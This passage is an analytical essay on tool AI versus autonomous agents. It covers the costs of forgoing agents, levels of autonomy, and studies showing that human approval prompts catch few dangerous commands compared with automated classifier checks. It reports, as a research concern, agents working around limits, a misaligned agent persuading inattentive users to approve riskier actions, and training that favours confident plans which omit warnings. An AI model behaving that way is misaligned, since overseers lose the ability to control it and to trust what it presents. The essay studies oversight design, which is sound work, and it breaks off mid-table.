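Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that tool AI may undermine itself by producing plans that turn it into an agent. Suppose a hospital asks such a system for the best plan to shorten its waiting times with the staff and money it has. The AI is also one of the hospital's resources, and a plan in which it reschedules appointments all day may well work better than one in which the staff consult it once a week. This advantage grows as the system gets smarter. The AI's new role might not be obvious from the plan. The plan could be complicated and turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or it could lead the staff to consult the system so often, and follow its advice so reliably, that the system was effectively in charge.

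A reader objected that people could tell a tool to do one finite thing and stop. Armstrong replied that a tool told to "suggest a plan and stop" could still suggest a plan that would turn the tool into an agent. He is right, because the instruction limits what the system does next but not what the plan contains.

Armstrong's argument assumes only a system that looks for the most effective plan and answers honestly. Despite the argument's title, the tool doesn't have to want anything. Scientist AI would estimate probabilities instead of choosing plans, but its owner could ask which of several plans was most likely to work, and the answer might well be "give an agent the job." She would still have to decide whether to do it, and she could also ask how likely the plan was to cause harm. The argument therefore shows more about how tempting it would be to stop using the system as a tool than about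 what the system would do. Another reader asked how to prevent people from adding agency little by little when each addition seems like a good idea.

Someone could also turn the tool itself into an agent. Bengio and colleagues concede this in the 2025 paper and explain how. A program queries Scientist AI about what an agent would do to achieve a certain goal, carries out the answer, and includes the result in its next query. Today's coding agents run on essentially the same loop, which any competent programmer could write.

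Bengio and colleagues propose that another copy of Scientist AI should screen the questions and answers, and refuse any that carry too much risk. This would catch many accidents, but an owner could remove the screening, and anyone planning to build a weapon would have good reason to. They therefore also call for security measures, laws and treaties, and say that technical solutions alone can't deal with the problem. Their design is still safer in one respect if the predictor truly has no goals, because it then becomes an agent only when somebody builds the loop that lets it act. A model that had picked up goals during training might be dangerous before then.

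### Agency that nobody asked for

Models may pick up goals in this way. The 2026 safety case calls the problem *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may be unable to see in the system's answers. A mild example is flattery, which a model can learn if its trainers reward answers that people like.

Bengio and colleagues use this as an argument against current training methods, but it could also apply to their own. Planning helps with hard problems, so a network under enough pressure to predict well might develop something like an internal planner with its own goals. They reply that such a planner would do serious harm only by giving false answers in a coordinated pattern, which their training would penalise and never reward. They also want the system to spell out the statements its predictions rely on, so that people can inspect them. They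 acknowledge that some of what a network represents may never be put into words, and that no one has yet found a way to uncover all the information a model contains.

#### Is an agent a thin layer over a predictor?

If hard tasks require agency, then giving up agents also means giving up intelligence, much as Gwern argued. A common reply is that most of a model's ability comes from predicting a fixed body of text, and that turning it into an agent adds only a short program and some extra training. The 2025 paper gives this view some support. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model trained only to predict human text has no goals, but it will behave like an agent if the prompt describes a goal and a program carries out what it writes.

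The extra training is a small addition, but it matters a great deal. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned by predicting text and rewarded it for solving problems whose answers a computer could check. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

The reward may have only brought out what was already there. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving models many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems as the reward-trained versions. On this evidence, the training made models reliably produce answers they could already produce occasionally. That supports the thin-layer view as a theory of where knowledge comes from, but it is less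 reassuring in practice. A system that is right once in a hundred attempts is of little use unless its answers are very easy to check, and long tasks need many correct steps in a row.

Time horizons have grown rapidly since then, and the clearest gains have come on work that a computer can check, which fits the same pattern. This makes the thin-layer view harder to defend for long tasks than it was when Drexler wrote. It doesn't prove that reward training was responsible, because developers improved other things at the same time.

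Karnofsky's tool AI only has to leave actions to people, so a developer could train a model with rewards and then offer it without the power to act. The Scientist AI design, by contrast, rules out rewards that would give the predictor preferences about the future, which excludes much of how companies now train agents. LawZero would need to get comparable abilities another way and has not yet shown that it can.

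### What it might cost to do without agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for RAND, estimates how much richer an economy with agents could become by 2045. It compares a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which AI can replace them entirely.

In his model, output depends on capital, labour and the stock of ideas. In Tool World, AI tools make human researchers 10% to 90% more productive, but population growth still limits the number of workers and researchers. In Agent World, companies can add workers by buying computing hardware. Each agent does the work of 1 to 10 people in ordinary production and 1 to 20 in research. At some point between 2026 and 2030, agents also become able to multiply faster than the hardware does. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with values drawn from these and other ranges, many of which he labels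 highly speculative.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth, mean | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Average annual growth, median | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean size of economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

The mean economy in Agent World ends up about 3.6 times as large as in Tool World. A few extreme simulations pull this figure up, including some in which the economy grows by several orders of magnitude. If both economies grew at their median rates for twenty years, Agent World would be only about 1.65 times as rich. In about 2% of the simulations, Tool World does slightly better because agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

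Sytsma presents Agent World as an upper bound, not a forecast. He makes two assumptions that favour agents: that somebody has solved the problem of making them safe, and that workers who lose their jobs find other things to do without unrest or a slump.

The model may also underestimate how much tools increase output. In its equations, they do so only by speeding up research, so software that halves the time an accountant needs to close the books adds nothing directly. Tool World also contains only narrow systems, whereas Scientist AI is meant to be general and eventually smarter than people. If such a system proposed better hypotheses than any human, research productivity could rise by far more than 90%, though people would still have to run many of the experiments. Part of the gap between the two worlds therefore comes from general intelligence rather than agency.

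Sytsma then estimates that the benefits of staying in Tool World, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to make up for the growth lost by 2045, depending on how much society dislikes risk. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times. He calls the first range relatively modest. As a rough illustration, if a catastrophe would cost as much as 100 years of current output, forgoing agents would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superhuman AI above 10%. Anyone who believes that figure, and believes that avoiding agents would remove most of the risk, should accept the trade, but someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand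 should not.

A society might accept this bargain even though no company in it would. Sytsma estimates that if agents became able to multiply one year sooner, the gain would be worth about 60% of annual GDP. A developer who held back would give up its share of that gain and would still face the danger if a rival went ahead. Sytsma's model has only one economy, so it doesn't cover a country that bans agents while its neighbours use them. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can solve this problem, and hope that countries will agree more easily if safer systems can provide many of the same benefits.

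In Agent World, growth improves only marginally when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers. The enormous gains come when they make up 90% or more. In the model, a country that uses a few agents in its laboratories would therefore lose little by giving them up, and most of the gains come from handing over research almost completely. Bengio and colleagues consider AI research a particularly dangerous job to give to agents.

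## The case for matching autonomy to the task

Many developers and researchers prefer to decide task by task how much autonomy an agent should have. A manager might let an agent reword a draft alone but still want to approve every bank transfer, even if the same model does both. On this view, autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the model is. Opponents of full autonomy instead want a limit that applies to every task, and supporters of tool AI want a stricter one.

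An agent's autonomy should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone can undo it, and how reliably the agent has done such work before. Shavit and colleagues think that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) advises companies to picture an AI system as a very new, very junior person, then decide when that person should stop and check, and what information would show that the work was on track.

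### When an approval is worth the time

Suppose an approval takes one minute and the reviewer catches half of the agent's errors. If the agent gets an action wrong with probability *p*, and an error takes *L* minutes to fix, each approval saves an average of 0.5 × *p* × *L* minutes of repair time. Asking for approval is worthwhile when this is more than one minute, or when *p* is greater than 2/*L*.

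| Action | Cost of an error (minutes) | Ask if the error rate is above | Error-free trials needed to stop asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a draft | 10 | 20% | 14 |
| Changing records that have a backup | 60 | 3.3% | About 90 |
| Deleting a database that has no backup | 10,000 | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

The last column shows how many trials in a row the agent would have to get right before its user could be 95% confident that its error rate was below the threshold. An agent could pass the test for drafts in an afternoon, but hardly anyone will supervise 15,000 database deletions, and a new version of the model would arguably have to start again. Proven reliability is therefore a good reason to relax supervision of small, frequent actions, but it is very hard to establish for rare actions where an error would be disastrous. For those, making a backup helps far more than any realistic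 amount of testing, because it reduces the time lost to an error from 10,000 minutes to 60.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this position. It defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and separates this from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

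The five levels are named after the user's role. Feng and colleagues illustrate them with one agent, which keeps the same model and tools at every level, and one request for research on the use of generative AI in the United States.

| Level and role | How the research gets done | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | She plans and does the work. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports and completes her code | Everything; the agent acts only when she asks or agrees |
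| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She gives it the reading and keeps the data analysis | Change its work directly, or take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent does the work, and asks her which areas to explore and whether its references are reliable | Comment, pause it and request changes, but not take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent chooses the sources, the data and the format of the report | Decide beforehand which actions need approval, then supply passwords and confirm or reject |
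| 5. Observer | The agent does everything, including several rounds of rewriting | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

The agent also responds differently to obstacles. When the collaborator's agent can't get past a paywall, it tells her, and she decides it can skip the article. The approver's agent asks for a password and ignores whatever it still can't open. The observer's agent keeps trying until it finds a solution, or changes its approach to avoid the problem.

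Feng and colleagues don't treat a higher level of autonomy as a better one. The operator level suits expert users doing work where mistakes have serious consequences, and the collaborator level suits people who want to learn a skill by practising it. The approver level is best for jobs with many low-stakes decisions. They think the observer level's risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for agents in sealed-off environments and for material so complex that a person who stepped in would make the result worse.

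Engineers were ranking automation this way long before language models. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) used a ten-point scale. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person. The researchers applied the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They recommended that designers first consider the effects on the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious its errors would be.

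The older scheme handles some current agents better because it separates choosing from acting. When the programmer in the bug-fixing example used manual mode, the agent worked out the repair alone but could not run a command until she agreed. On the newer scale, it plans like a level 4 agent but waits for permission like a level 1 agent. The older scheme gives it a high level for choosing actions and level 5 for carrying them out. The newer scale describes conversation better. It captures the difference between asking a user what she wants from a report and asking her to confirm a format the agent has already picked.

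### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body should issue autonomy certificates, each stating the highest level at which a particular agent may operate. The body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

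A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If a developer added a tool that could alter a database, she would have to renew the certificate, perhaps through a faster procedure if the change was minor. Other developers could use certificates to choose agents that work well together. For example, a team of only level 1 agents would be useless because they would all be waiting to be given work.

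To find an agent's level, testers would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reached a required success rate, it would count as level 5. If not, a person would approve or reject its actions, then offer advice, and so on until the agent passed. Its level would depend on the least involvement it needed to pass.

This procedure doesn't fit the theory very well. Feng and colleagues want to keep capability and autonomy separate, but the procedure measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which depends heavily on its capability. A badly made agent that never asks for anything and fails half its tasks acts entirely alone, yet it wouldn't qualify as level 5. The body issuing certificates would presumably worry about it more than about a competent agent.

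Readers might also learn less about human involvement from the certificate than they would expect, because the user in this scheme can be another AI agent. An agent certified at the approver level could get every approval from software, with no person involved.

### Seven practices and their costs

A level of autonomy describes the user's role, but someone must still build the system so that the user can perform it. Shavit and colleagues suggest seven practices that keep or replace different kinds of human input.

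1. **Checking suitability.** The deployer or user tests the agent in realistic conditions before giving it a goal, so a person still decides whether to delegate at all. Good tests are expensive, and they can miss rare situations.
2. **Setting limits and requiring approval.** A person approves the most serious actions, such as a large, irreversible payment, and the system forbids others entirely. This makes the agent slower and less useful, and people who must approve many actions have little time to think about each.
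3. **Choosing default behaviour.** The developer trains the model to make sensible assumptions, for example that users would prefer it not to spend their money. This replaces some of the instructions a user would otherwise write and leaves her to answer questions about the rest, but too many questions are annoying and can intrude on her privacy.
4. **Making activity legible.** The user sees the agent's reasoning and a record of its actions, which helps her to interrupt it or review its work. The reasoning can run to thousands of words per action, and the model may not have relied on it.
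5. **Monitoring automatically.** A second AI system takes over some of the watching and reviewing. It adds computing costs and privacy risks, and a malicious message that hijacks the agent may hijack the monitor as well.
6. **Making agents attributable.** An identifier links the agent to a person who can answer for it. This adds no human input during the task, though it may make the user more careful beforehand. It could also enable surveillance, and criminals would try to forge it.
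7. **Keeping agents interruptible.** The user can always stop the agent or withdraw its access to something, such as her bank details. The cost is half-finished work: an agent stopped while arranging a meeting for five people may have invited only two of them.

For the last problem, Shavit and colleagues suggest that an agent should prepare for a shutdown before starting work, perhaps with a small program that would tell the two guests the meeting might not happen. They also want the user to be able to stop any other agents that her agent has started.

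Limiting what an agent may do does not always prevent harm, which is a problem for the whole position. An agent that may send email but may not make payments could, without breaking its rule, email a colleague and persuade him to pay. Shavit and colleagues recommend restricting and monitoring an agent's contact with the outside world, but they doubt that current sandboxes can reliably contain highly capable agents. They also say that all seven practices together are not enough to remove the risks of present systems.

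### How companies state the position now

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026, leaves much of the choice to users. In the company's Claude apps, a user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". She might always allow the agent to read her calendar but require approval before it invites anyone to a meeting.

Anthropic acknowledges that approving each step works less well for a job with dozens of actions, because users sometimes tune out the repeated prompts. Claude Code therefore has a Plan Mode, in which the agent presents its whole plan at the start. The user can edit the plan before approving it and can still step in later. Anthropic finds that users tend to want to exercise judgement most on the overall strategy. That is a good reason to offer the feature, but it doesn't show that approving a plan prevents as much harm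 as approving each step.

A plan also can't cover everything. In Anthropic's example, an agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent doesn't know the limit, so it asks whether to fetch the company's expense policy. Anthropic trains its models on ambiguous situations like this one and rewards them for pausing rather than assuming. It says the right balance between asking too often and too rarely is unsolved.

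In September 2026, Microsoft AI released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation, covering the models it trains itself. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

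This rule directly addresses the agent that persuades a colleague to make a payment. It would also restrain the observer's agent at the paywall, which could try other sources but could not use somebody else's password. Matching autonomy to the task depends on such restraint, because a carefully chosen limit is worth little if the agent works around it. So far, though, the rule is only an intention, as Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

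Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, relies less on the model's good behaviour. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he argues that companies should treat a model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or come under an outsider's control. They should assume from the start that the model is compromised, and keep the controls on its access and actions outside the model, where it can't tamper with them. An authorised person should always be able to pause or shut it down mid-task.

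Nadella also wants companies to be able to reconstruct how a result came about without relying on the model's own explanation. He supports using models to test one another, but warns that a company may end up with one opaque model monitoring another, or "nested black boxes". This is a fair objection to relying on automatic monitoring alone.

An agent can have an emergency stop and still be fully autonomous, as is the case for Feng and colleagues' observer. A stop button only limits how long a mistake can continue, and only if somebody notices it.

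### Who sets the level, and whether it lasts

Feng and colleagues address their framework mainly to developers. Anthropic lets users choose many of the settings, while Nadella wants each organisation to determine what a model can access, independently of the company that supplies it. Developers, users and organisations all have a reasonable claim to make these decisions. A developer knows most about how often the model fails, but the user may be the only one who knows that a folder called "old_backups" holds the sole copy of something important. An employer can see risks to the business that an employee in a hurry might ignore.

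None of them necessarily represents outsiders, such as the customers whose records an agent might delete. An independent certificate might help, but Feng and colleagues propose it as a way to communicate and cap an agent's level of autonomy, and they leave open who would require developers to get one.

Competition is likely to push the level of autonomy up, as Gwern argued. Shavit and colleagues add that this pressure is hard to resist when agents succeed on average and fail only in rare but serious cases. For example, if a company's unsupervised coding agents occasionally leave security flaws, its rivals see the new features immediately, but the flaws stay hidden until someone exploits them.

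The level of autonomy would probably rise even if developers had no rivals. Engineers at Anthropic divide the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. They write that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. But they think the downside of *not* using agents has grown too, so the calculation "tips heavily toward adoption" as long as developers can make the products safe. They propose capping the damage, for instance by controlling the agent's environment.

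This reasoning sometimes leads a company to hold back. Anthropic judged in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to release, though the engineers expected a broader release of similar models. Supporters of matching would defend both withholding this model and releasing similar ones more broadly, since the level of autonomy should change with the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues would presumably object that this approach sets no level that developers must never exceed.

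A low autonomy setting may not last in use either, since experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions by hand and Anthropic has loosened the default. A certificate based on the original settings would mean little after such a change, so it would have to cover the loosest setting a user could select, or the employer would have to lock the setting.

Even when the setting is locked, the user can still approve whatever the agent requests. Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. They also point out that companies' safety rules can overstate the difference between levels of autonomy. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself, while another can do so only if its user clicks "approve" once. A test without a user would rate only the first as dangerous, although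 in practice the two carry similar risks.

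## Does human approval of each action prevent harm?

Requiring a person to approve each action makes an agent safer only if that person refuses the dangerous requests. Approvals also use up much of the time that delegation would save, so it matters how much harm they prevent. Research on automation gave reasons to doubt this safeguard long before language models existed. In 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

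### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to industrial plant operators and pilots once machines do most of the work. Engineers often automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the jobs they couldn't automate, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, pointed out that automation makes both jobs harder.

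Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. An expert who has spent a long time watching a machine do the work may have become a beginner again. She will also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, and she may not know what state the plant is in. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour early for their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

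Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The arrangement is also flawed in principle, because a company installs a computer to make better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since an operator who works more slowly and considers fewer factors than the computer can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

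A programmer can't overlook a permission prompt the way an operator can overlook a quiet control panel, because the agent stops until she answers. But nearly all prompts are harmless, so a dangerous one may be as rare as a fault in the plant, and clicking "approve" can become as automatic as filling in the log. Bainbridge's point about context applies more directly, because someone who has let an agent write code for two hours may have to judge a command without knowing why the agent needs it.

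### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect even the first permission prompt a person reviews in a day. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view, and a permission prompt always shows the model's choice first.

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as permission prompts pile up. Unlike automation bias, it should lessen with fewer prompts. In simulations without human participants, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that asking a reviewer who gets tired about more actions can make an agent less safe.

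Prompts may also contain too little information for even an alert person to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only a one-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched to automatic approval, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, they had approved a command without being shown what it would do to their files. For example, a prompt may name a script but not show its contents. These reports can't show how often approvals fail, since people have little reason to report the ones that go well.

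Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners considered how risky an action was, how much it affected, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. How closely they reviewed actions also depended on how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference, so software shouldn't treat them as permission for later actions. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, because an agent that is refused one command may pursue the same bad idea with another.

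### How people use approvals in practice

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions by hand than newcomers do, but interrupt the agent more often. In its February 2026 usage study, Anthropic concludes from this pattern that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thinks regulators should focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and step in when necessary.

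The study doesn't show which way of supervising prevents more harm. Even experienced users interrupted only about 9% of the agent's stretches of work, sometimes just because it was slow. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. It also notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, so the same habits might not work in law or medicine. Users also can't interrupt in time to stop a command that does its damage in a second.

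In the study, only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built appeared to be irreversible. If a person had to approve only those, an agent that took 100 actions would need approval less than once on average. But the software would have to recognise the irreversible actions, and the 0.8% is an estimate by Claude, which often couldn't see the system around the agent.

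Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3 requests in 100 deserved a refusal. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do push back when they have something larger to consider. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may just prefer a different approach.

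Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without an automated check, many of these users would probably have no check.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

These findings were part of Anthropic's case for auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a separate AI classifier. The classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approvals. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic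 said it would extend this to most Claude apps.

To compare the automated check with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was altered to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

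Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, the check and the testers both blocked 137 commands (937 − 800), and neither blocked the remaining 110 (1,053 − 937 − 6).

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
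| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed permission from both the check and the tester, 943 commands (89.6%) would have been blocked, compared with 937 (89.0%) under the check alone and 13.6% under the tester's decisions alone.

The testers were especially poor at catching what the check missed. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands the check allowed, but they stopped only 6. Some dangerous commands may be hard for both to detect. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so a few difficult ones, each used many times, might explain the gap.

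Fatigue accounts for only part of the failure. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Roughly five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts, so reducing the number of prompts would not have been enough. The drop could overstate the effect of fatigue, because people who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth sooner.

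The fewer errors a reviewer catches, the higher the agent's error rate must be for an approval to be worth a minute of someone's time. If a mistaken action would take 60 minutes to repair and the reviewer catches half of the agent's errors, asking for approval makes sense when the error rate is above 3.3%. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, the error rate has to be above about 12%. The testers' approvals may have been ineffective, but most testers probably spent far less than a minute on each prompt.

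### What the experiment leaves open

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read a command before approving it than a programmer whose own database is at stake. They may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment matters much. But they also knew that somebody was assessing them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also sells the product, and it benefits if customers leave agents running for hours. It says that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though keen users may have adopted it first. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with simulated attacks. After Anthropic improved the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo worked with Anthropic on the testing, so the results are only partly independent.

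A clearly dangerous command is also a fairly easy test for an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the system, reports a harder test, in which the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The user knows better than any software what she agreed to, so a prompt should help most in these cases.

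Anthropic still advises users to review changes to high-stakes infrastructure themselves. In the earlier account, it calls the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such infrastructure. This advice is compatible with the experiment if careful reviewers do much better than 13.6%, which seems likely, but the experiment didn't measure it.

Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

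Other companies are replacing approval prompts with automatic review. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that its version interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. This figure indicates how much work users avoid, but it doesn't measure how much harm gets through.

### When people do catch mistakes

The experiment tested one kind of approval, in which a person answers yes or no to a single command. People have done better under other conditions.

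Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They blocked about 68% of the overreach when the count excludes a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people were happy to allow.

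Yan's participants probably did so much better than Anthropic's testers for several reasons. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third concerned overreach, so participants who were suspicious were soon proved right. The participants also had only to supervise the assistant, whereas the testers had code to write. Even so, about a third of the participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, though nobody had asked it to.

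In another group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. The model referred all seven cases of overreach to the participant, who made the final decision, so the study didn't test letting software refuse actions by itself.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so their protection depended mostly on the answers they gave during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. It is unclear why they approved more than the other groups, but writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

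People can also review an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes caused a visible failure, and sometimes introduced a defect that passed the automatic tests. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

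This fits Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. It also means that reviewing results cannot fully replace approving actions, even when the results are easy to undo, because a reviewer may never notice that one needs undoing.

People can do more than approve or reject an agent's actions. They can correct errors, explain what they prefer and supply knowledge the agent lacks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes several studies in which agents performed better with a person in the loop than on their own. The studies measured how well the agents did their tasks, not how much harm people prevented. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing the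 results.

Reviewing a plan gives a person a better chance to use what she knows. She can see that the agent has misunderstood the goal, which a single command may not show. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do use this chance, but Anthropic's experiment did not include a dangerous plan, so users may be good at rejecting plans they dislike but poor at rejecting plans that would do damage.

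### Oversight that wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing agents gradually damages the abilities a person needs to do it.

When an agent does the work, its user has fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives and learn from her mistakes. She becomes less familiar with the code she has to review, so she relies on shortcuts. She may treat the agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. A beginner may never learn the skills to do better. Experts also rely on AI too much, especially just outside their own field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in a programming language she doesn't know.

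Anthropic has found that people who know more about a task's subject have more successful sessions with an agent. If using agents erodes that knowledge, delegation could eventually become less useful as well as less safe.

The evidence that people get worse at supervising agents over the long term is still indirect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite an observational study of deskilling among doctors who perform colonoscopies, early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and accounts by developers who find supervising agents stultifying. None of these measured whether supervisors catch fewer errors over months. Anthropic's testers did get worse, but within a single session, and they might have recovered after a night's sleep.

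#### Training on careless approvals

The decline in users' attention could also affect the agents. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge working agents partly by how often users approve their actions. If users stop paying attention, their approvals no longer show that the work was good.

Suppose an agent can present a database change in two ways. One plan lists the affected records and includes a warning that there is no recent backup. The other is short and confidently worded, and omits the warning. An alert reviewer would prefer the first, but a tired one would probably approve the second more quickly. If the developer counts approvals as successes, training will favour plans like the second, even if nobody intends it. Those plans give later reviewers even less reason to stop and think, which makes approval of similar plans more likely.

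Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present this as a potential feedback loop and don't document a case of it in an agent. But something similar seems to produce flattery in chatbots, since people tend to prefer models that agree with them. Approvals can also be misleading. If a developer had trained a model on the testers' answers in Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 clearly dangerous commands would have counted as acceptable.

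#### Remedies

The paper proposes six kinds of remedy and recommends combining them. Developers would have to build some into their software, while others are up to the organisations that use agents.

| Kind of remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
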